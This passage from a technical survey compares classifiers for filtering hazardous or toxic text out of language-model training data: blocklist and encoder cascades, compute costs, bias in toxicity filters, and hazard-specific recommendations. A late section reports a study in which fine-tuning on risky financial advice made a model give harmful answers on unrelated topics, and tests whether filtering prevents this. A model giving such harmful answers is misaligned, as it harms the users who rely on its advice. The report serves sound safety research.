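
Llama used about two-thirds of the compute, and ModernBERT's two passes used 0.25% of the training FLOPs. The amount Llama uses doesn't grow with the corpus, so if the same training set were used for a filter on 10 trillion tokens, ModernBERT would use most of the compute.

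If the researchers used the standard formula of 2 × parameters × tokens, the table implies that ModernBERT processed about 88 billion pretraining tokens, or 18% of the total, although the blocklist escalated only 8.42% of the documents. The annealing figures give a similar ratio. Escalated documents were apparently about twice as long as average, which is expected because a longer document has more chances to contain two blocked terms. A developer who estimated compute from the share of documents would therefore underestimate it by a factor of two. At this escalation rate, the 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 9,700 GPU-hours, compared with 2,800 in the first example.

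O'Brien and colleagues report that the end-to-end filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. They measured 15,632 GPU-hours for training. Filtering therefore used about 18% as many GPU-hours as training, roughly 22 times the percentage calculated from FLOPs.

They don't explain the gap, but ModernBERT's arithmetic can't be the main cause. At the speed their GPUs reached in training, 558 trillion FLOPs per second, the two ModernBERT passes would take 38 GPU-hours. Encoders use a GPU less efficiently than a large training run does. But even at the 50,000 tokens per second that Warner and colleagues measured on an RTX 4090, a slower card, they would take about 540 GPU-hours, leaving more than 2,300 GPU-hours unexplained.

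The most likely explanation is that the GPUs sat idle while the CPUs worked. The FLOP count deliberately excludes CPU work, and the blocklist runs entirely on CPUs. If it ran on the GPU machines, all 80 GPUs would count towards the 1.5 days even while idle. The search can also be slow if the program looks for the 6,178 terms one at a time, because it then scans each document thousands of times. Aho–Corasick, a standard algorithm, finds all the terms in one scan. Loading, decompressing and tokenizing half a trillion tokens would add more time.

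Other causes could have slowed the GPUs themselves. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT with 32-bit numbers. If they also ran it that way, it would have been considerably slower than with 16-bit numbers. Padding could have wasted more time, since escalated documents vary in length. And if they divided the corpus evenly among the GPUs, some would have finished early and been idle until the rest were done.

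At the RTX 4090 speed, ModernBERT-large could process all 550 billion tokens in about 3,060 GPU-hours. The cascade, as run, occupied nearly as many GPU-hours as a well-tuned encoder would need to read the whole corpus without a blocklist. To get the saving the formula predicts, the developer should run the first stage on CPU machines, save the escalated documents, and only then rent GPUs.

Neither percentage applies directly to another project. The filter's running time doesn't depend on the size of the model being trained, so for a model ten times as large trained on the same data, the same inefficient run would equal about 1.8% of the training time.

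### fastText or a probe as the first stage

Two blocked terms are enough to escalate a document of any length, so a blocklist escalates too many long documents. fastText escalates too few, because its averaging can hide a single hazardous passage. Scoring documents in pieces helps, and the extra false alarms matter little in a first stage because they only add to the second stage's work.

fastText has two advantages over a list. It can add up many weak signals, none of which would belong on a blocklist, and it gives a score, so the developer can lower the threshold until recall is high enough. However, the escalation rate may rise steeply. In the mathematics test in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, fastText had to flag 47.9% of the sample to find nearly all the target pages. With an encoder as the second stage, that would save only about half the GPU-hours.

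Training fastText on an easier question should give a better first stage. The first stage only has to recognise that a page concerns microbiology, not tell a hazardous protocol from a harmless one, and a page's words are good evidence of its subject. The positive examples should include news stories, forum posts and lecture notes on microbiology as well as papers, so that the model doesn't just learn the style of papers.

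The developer can also use both, escalating a document if either the blocklist or fastText flags it. Suppose the blocklist catches 97% of hazardous documents and fastText catches half of the remaining 3%. Together they catch 98.5%, but fastText also escalates some harmless documents that the blocklist would not. Since both rely on vocabulary, they will tend to miss the same hazardous documents, such as those that describe a method in everyday words or in another language.

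A linear probe could catch some of those, because its embeddings depend on context, but the developer has to pay for the embeddings. The table compares the GPU cost of several first stages on the 10-trillion-token corpus, with ModernBERT-large as the second stage each time. The 5% rates are assumptions, and the fastText row is calculated as if the share of tokens escalated equals the share of documents escalated.

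| First stage | Tokens escalated | GPU-hours, both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 55,600 |
| Blocklist or fastText, assumed rate | 5% | 2,800 |
| Blocklist, rate implied by O'Brien and colleagues | 17.5% | 9,700 |
| fastText, rate from the mathematics test | 47.9% | 26,600 |
| Probe on ModernBERT-base embeddings, assumed rate | 5% | 23,600 |

Embedding the corpus takes nearly all of the probe's 23,600 GPU-hours. This is reasonable if the developer needs the embeddings anyway, for example to remove near-duplicates or to refit the probe whenever the definition of hazardous changes. Luxical's embeddings need no GPU and would bring the compute close to fastText's, but Luxical probably ignores most rare technical terms.

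### When one stage is enough

A blocklist alone may be enough when the developer can accept losing harmless text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, and used keyword patterns to remove most of that text, including nearly all negative portrayals of AI. The patterns flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later phase. The models kept comparable scores on general tests, as O'Brien and colleagues' did. The paper considers the method probably unsuitable for production models and suggests multi-stage filters or fine-tuned classifiers for greater precision.

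*Position* (2026), a paper warning that filtering methods could be used for censorship, notes that keyword matching can remove specific facts or events more easily than abstract concepts, which take a model to remove.

An encoder alone is the better choice when a full pass takes little compute compared with training. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 million H100-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured. A full pass with ModernBERT-large would take 55,600 GPU-hours, about 2% of that, and would remove the risk that a blocklist clears hazardous documents the encoder never checks. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the same corpus, the full pass would take about a fifth of the training time, so a cascade is much easier to justify.

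Cascades are also worthwhile when the final stage is a large language model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that further stages can raise precision. If a blocklist and an encoder together flagged 1% of the tokens, a 70-billion-parameter teacher could review them in roughly 100,000 GPU-hours on an RTX 4090, based on the same rough scaling that gave 10 million for the whole corpus. That is nearly twice the GPU time needed to run ModernBERT-large over everything. The review can only return documents to the training data, and Chen and colleagues' second step made their filter worse, so the developer should first have experts check a sample of the documents the teacher would return.

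## How the choice changes with the kind of hazard

Most of the evidence so far comes from biology and medicine, where a document is hazardous because of the facts it contains. A filter for hate speech also has to judge the writer's attitude to the hateful words in a document, and a filter for hacking material has to handle computer code.

### Biology and chemistry

Specialist terms show what a page is about, but not whether it is dangerous. A vaccine trial, a hospital's rules for handling samples and a news report on an outbreak may all name the same strain as a hazardous paper. Some pesticides belong to the same chemical family as nerve agents, so a farm-safety leaflet shares vocabulary with a text on chemical weapons. The n-gram model's weakness matters most here, because it easily finds pages on the subject but is bad at telling which of them are dangerous. It therefore belongs in the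 first stage of a cascade, where O'Brien and colleagues put their blocklist.

In chemistry, the same compound can have several names. Aspirin can appear as acetylsalicylic acid, 2-acetoxybenzoic acid or the registry number 50-78-2. A fastText model learns nothing about names missing from its training examples, and an encoder may not associate the number with aspirin either. The developer can add synonyms from a chemical database to the blocklist.

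### Hate speech and extremism

The same hateful sentence can be an attack, a quotation or a complaint. A court judgment may quote a threat in full, a historian may reprint propaganda to analyse it, and a victim may repeat an insult. The words that decide the label ("the defendant wrote") can be far from the quoted passage, so an n-gram model's inability to use distant context matters more here than in biology. An encoder can connect the two only if both fit in its window. Flagging a page when any one of its chunks scores high risks false positives, because a chunk may contain the quotation without its introduction.

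In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues describe HarmFormer, an encoder built to make this distinction. It is a fine-tuned Longformer (a transformer designed for long texts) with a window of 1,024 tokens. Its five classification heads cover hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Each head labels a page as safe, topical or toxic. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, as a news report on a riot does.

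The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o with a detailed prompt, labelled 3 million web pages, a third each from Common Crawl and two filtered web datasets, C4 and FineWeb. The team discarded most of the safe pages, then trained on 253,000 pages and tested on 14,000. The table compares the encoders they tried.

| Encoder | Window (tokens) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateBERT, as released | 512 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
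| HateBERT, fine-tuned | 512 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 512 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 512 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned (HarmFormer) | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

HateBERT is a version of BERT retrained to detect abusive language. Fine-tuning it on labelled web pages more than doubled its F1, while switching to another encoder or a longer window added at most 0.04. Mendu and colleagues did not test an n-gram model or a linear probe, so the study doesn't show that this task needs an encoder. Precision would be lower on a real corpus, because the test set contains few safe pages.

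The test labels came from GPT-4o, the teacher, so the scores measure agreement with it. The team had separately checked GPT-4o against two experts' labels on 491 pages. The next table gives F1 for both comparisons.

| Harm | GPT-4o against experts | HarmFormer against GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
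| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any toxic content | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Sexual content was easy for both models to detect because it has a distinctive vocabulary. Hate and violence was the hardest category for HarmFormer, and most of its false positives were pages that reported a harm without endorsing it. GPT-4o made the same mistake, so HarmFormer learned it from GPT-4o's labels. A better student model would not fix this, but more expert labels on news reports might.

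Mendu and colleagues also compared classifiers on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI published for testing moderation tools. HarmFormer's F1 was 0.73, against 0.66 for Perspective API (Google's toxicity-scoring service) and 0.70 for the best of three set-ups of Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta. The GPT-4o prompt reached 0.80. HarmFormer had higher recall than Perspective API (0.84 against 0.55) but lower precision (0.64 against 0.82), so part of its lead over Perspective API may come from the choice of thresholds.

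A filter's ability to distinguish discussion from promotion affects a lot of text. GPT-4o labeled 3.9% of FineWeb pages toxic and 10.6% topical, so a filter that could not tell them apart might remove up to 14.5% of pages to eliminate the 3.9% that are toxic.

### Toxicity filters in open corpora

Developers of open corpora usually group insults, hate speech and sexual content together as "toxicity". Many have relied on lists of banned web addresses. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) says these lists may work against pornography but are not aimed at other offensive text.

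*Dolma* (2024), the report on an English corpus of 3 trillion tokens, describes an influential alternative that scores each sentence of web text separately and deletes those above a threshold. It uses two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise explicit content, both trained on the Jigsaw dataset of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Scoring by sentence makes a short insult easier to detect on a long page, but it also means a quotation is scored without the sentence that introduces it.

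The developers compared two thresholds by training language models with 1.2 billion parameters on the filtered text. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. The stricter filter generally gave better benchmark scores, but the developers chose 0.4 to keep the corpus large enough. The benchmarks tested general ability, so the better scores don't show that the stricter filter was good at finding toxic text. Because it removed about a third of the text, it probably removed a lot of badly written text too.

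All three families of student appear in later work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reuses the two fastText classifiers from *Dolma* on openly licensed text. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a DeBERTaV3-base encoder fine-tuned on 320,000 Jigsaw examples. *Apertus* uses small networks on frozen XLM-RoBERTa embeddings. It takes most of its labels from the dataset behind *Toxicity of the Commons*, which scores text on five scales, such as religious bias and violence. *Apertus* counts any score above zero as toxic.

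Other recent reports give less detail about the classifier. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) prompted a language model to score the documents used to train its toxicity classifier. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a Hindi model, describes setting aside the documents that scored worst for toxicity and publishing them separately for research. They made up 0.6% of the documents and 1.7% of the tokens, so they were longer than average. The web pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) removes pages with banned words in their URLs, about 1% of the pool.

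Training on Jigsaw labels may limit these filters more than the choice between fastText and DeBERTa. Jigsaw's comments are short remarks between editors, whereas a web page can argue calmly and without insults for expelling a minority. Detectors of abusive language can transfer badly to web pages, where HateBERT's recall was 0.29 before fine-tuning.

### Whose text the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data:

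- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia
- picking documents by a signal such as Reddit votes
- keeping text that resembles high-quality documents
- running a toxicity classifier
- applying word lists or similar rules
- blocking listed web addresses
- having people choose or check the text
- following an internal safety policy

Stranisci and Hardmeier list only four models or model families under toxicity classifiers (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning) and ten for which they found no filtering strategy. Ten is a little too high because it includes GPT-4, and *Dolma* notes that OpenAI used word lists and classifiers to remove erotic content from GPT-4's pretraining data. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that recent reports describe their filters more vaguely than earlier reports did.

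They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They looked up the people named on those pages in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions of them each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
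| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| fastText trained on Jigsaw | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Similarity to upvoted web pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

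The word lists and the two small classifiers (fastText and profanity-check) generally removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters reduce harmful text but also make vulnerable groups less visible. The effect on the whole corpus is small, since women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, 21.4% after the fastText filter and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list.

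Some of these removals are probably correct. Pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women, so part of the gap comes from sexual content that the developer may want to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier had no human labels for the removed sentences, so their figures can't separate errors from correct removals.

The word lists' mistakes are the easiest to recognise. The most frequent matches for the HateBase list included "slave", "married to" and "of white", which are common in history books and wedding announcements. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a word list rated a collection of academic papers as the most toxic corpus in the comparison, whereas a classifier rated a collection of web pages as the most toxic.

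The trained classifiers disagreed mostly about which sentences to remove. The fastText model flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText did. Perspective API flagged only 459, most of which the others flagged too. Filters based on similarity to good writing removed little toxic text. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those the other filters flagged as harmful.

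An encoder does not necessarily flag harmless slang less often than a fastText classifier. *SLAyiNG* (2025) collected 3,405 examples of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. The fastText hate classifier from Dolma flagged 7.81% of them at a threshold of 0.5, and a HateBERT model fine-tuned to detect implicit hate speech flagged 31.16%. Both models often gave high scores to reclaimed slurs and to drag slang such as "throw shade". These are false-positive rates at default thresholds, so they don't show which model would do better at equal recall. They do show that reading context doesn't help if the training examples never included a group's own way of talking.

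Removing such text may also make the language model more biased. In SLAyiNG, extra training on the paper's harmless examples improved a 1-billion-parameter model's score on a test of anti-queer bias.

### Offensive cybersecurity

Pages about hacking mix prose with code, and many help defenders. A manual on protecting a database has to show the malicious input programmers need to block. An intrusion-detection rule contains the pattern it matches. Security bulletins, malware analyses and classroom exercises share words such as "exploit" and "payload" with instructions for criminals.

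Code is hard for an n-gram model because programmers can rename every variable without changing what a program does, and a tokenizer that splits at spaces turns a whole expression into one rare word. The probe probably has a more serious weakness, since a frozen model that has seen little code may give an attack tool and a backup script nearly the same embedding. Fine-tuning an encoder that was pretrained partly on code, as ModernBERT was, seems the better starting point, but none of the studies described here compares the families on this hazard.

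Toxicity filters often skip code, so developers can't simply extend them to find hazardous code. *Apertus* exempted its code and mathematics datasets from toxicity filtering, and *Dolma* filtered code only for personal information and secrets such as passwords. In a different filter, *Apertus* used a large code model to rate part of a code collection for quality and educational value, and fine-tuned CodeBERT, a compact encoder for code, to rate the rest. The same method could work for hazardous code.

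Defining the hazard is the harder problem. Mendu and colleagues count tutorials on ethical hacking, in which people attack systems with the owner's permission, as topical, so their filter would keep them. That suits a developer who wants a model that doesn't encourage crime. A developer who wants the model to lack hacking skills would have to remove many of the same tutorials, since the techniques work the same with or without permission. Removing them would also take knowledge away from defenders, and a model might still work out some techniques from ordinary programming texts.

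By GPT-4o's labels, about 0.8% of Common Crawl pages promote illegal activities, and about a third of the toxic pages in this category concern hacking. That suggests roughly 0.3% of Common Crawl pages are hacking pages that promote crime. This estimate excludes pages that teach the same techniques for defence.

### Why behaviours are harder to filter than subjects

Some developers want to remove a behaviour, such as flattering the user, instead of a body of knowledge. In an Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tested whether filtering can do this. They used OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and studied supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example conversations so that it acts as an assistant. They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after this stage, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid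 and refusing harmful requests.

For each behaviour, they scored about 25,000 training examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. They compared the results with removing the same number of examples at random. The main methods were:

- a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which read every example
- a probe, trained on synthetic answers that showed or lacked the behaviour
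- comparison of the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning
- EK-FAC, which estimates from the training gradients how much each example influenced the model

Filtering with these methods mostly did no better than removing examples at random, except for refusals. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the examples did not make the model produce such phrases less often. Deleting the bold markers from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

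The methods did work when Rosser and Lee knew where the behaviour came from. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from the mixture.

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
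| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge did best. The probe came second and took much less compute to run, but it removed 1,417 harmless conversations, compared with 163 for the judge. The probe was trained on synthetic answers, so better examples might have narrowed the gap.

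This test was close to filtering out a subject, because the bad examples all gave financial advice and the rest were general conversations. A behaviour often has no such distinct set of documents. Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. The behaviour may be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so that no small set of examples is responsible. Or the model may have learned it earlier, as part of a general assistant character, so that any fine-tuning that strengthens this character brings it out.

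They lean towards the second explanation for OLMo 3, whose earlier training already included instructions and worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours, though some less strongly, but did not increase refusals. Adding back the examples that the judge or probe had linked to refusal did increase them, so refusals seem to depend on particular examples that a classifier can find.

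The study used a small sample of fine-tuning data and a shortened training method, so filtering a whole pretraining corpus might work better. Filtering was somewhat more effective when Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version of the model. But even if a student agrees perfectly with its teacher about which documents show a behaviour, removing those documents may not change how the model behaves. The developer therefore needs to train a model on the filtered data and compare it with one trained after random removal.

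### Matching the classifier to the hazard

Covering more hazard categories can take more compute, depending on the classifier. HarmFormer's five heads share one pass over the corpus. Five separate ModernBERT-large classifiers would need five passes, or about 278,000 GPU-hours for 10 trillion tokens, compared with 55,600 for one pass. An extra fastText model or probe adds little compute, and developers can refit probes on saved embeddings.

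Policy changes are a reason against using a fine-tuned encoder, but a cascade reduces the work they require if its first stage selects a broad subject, such as computer security. The developer can then change the definition of the hazard and rerun only the encoder on the selected pages.

The last column of the table shows whether each recommendation rests on experiments or on reasoning from how the classifiers work.

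| Hazard | Categories | Policy changes | First choice | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology or chemistry | One | Rare | Blocklist, then fine-tuned ModernBERT | Experiment, though a blocklist alone did about as well |
| Biology or chemistry | Several | Frequent | Probes on saved embeddings from a model that has read plenty of biology | Reasoning |
| Insults and pornography | One or two | Rare | fastText on single sentences | Reasoning, plus use in open corpora |
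| Hate speech and extremism | About five | Rare | One fine-tuned encoder with a head for each category and a "topical" label | Experiment, but only against other encoders and moderation tools |
| Hate speech and extremism | Many, or many languages | Frequent | Small classifiers on frozen multilingual embeddings | Reasoning, plus use in Apertus |
| Offensive cybersecurity | One or more | Frequent | fastText to find security pages, then a fine-tuned encoder that has seen code | Reasoning |
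| A model's behaviour | One | Any | Language-model judge on a limited dataset, or a probe if the judge costs too much | Experiment on fine-tuning data, where most behaviours did not respond |
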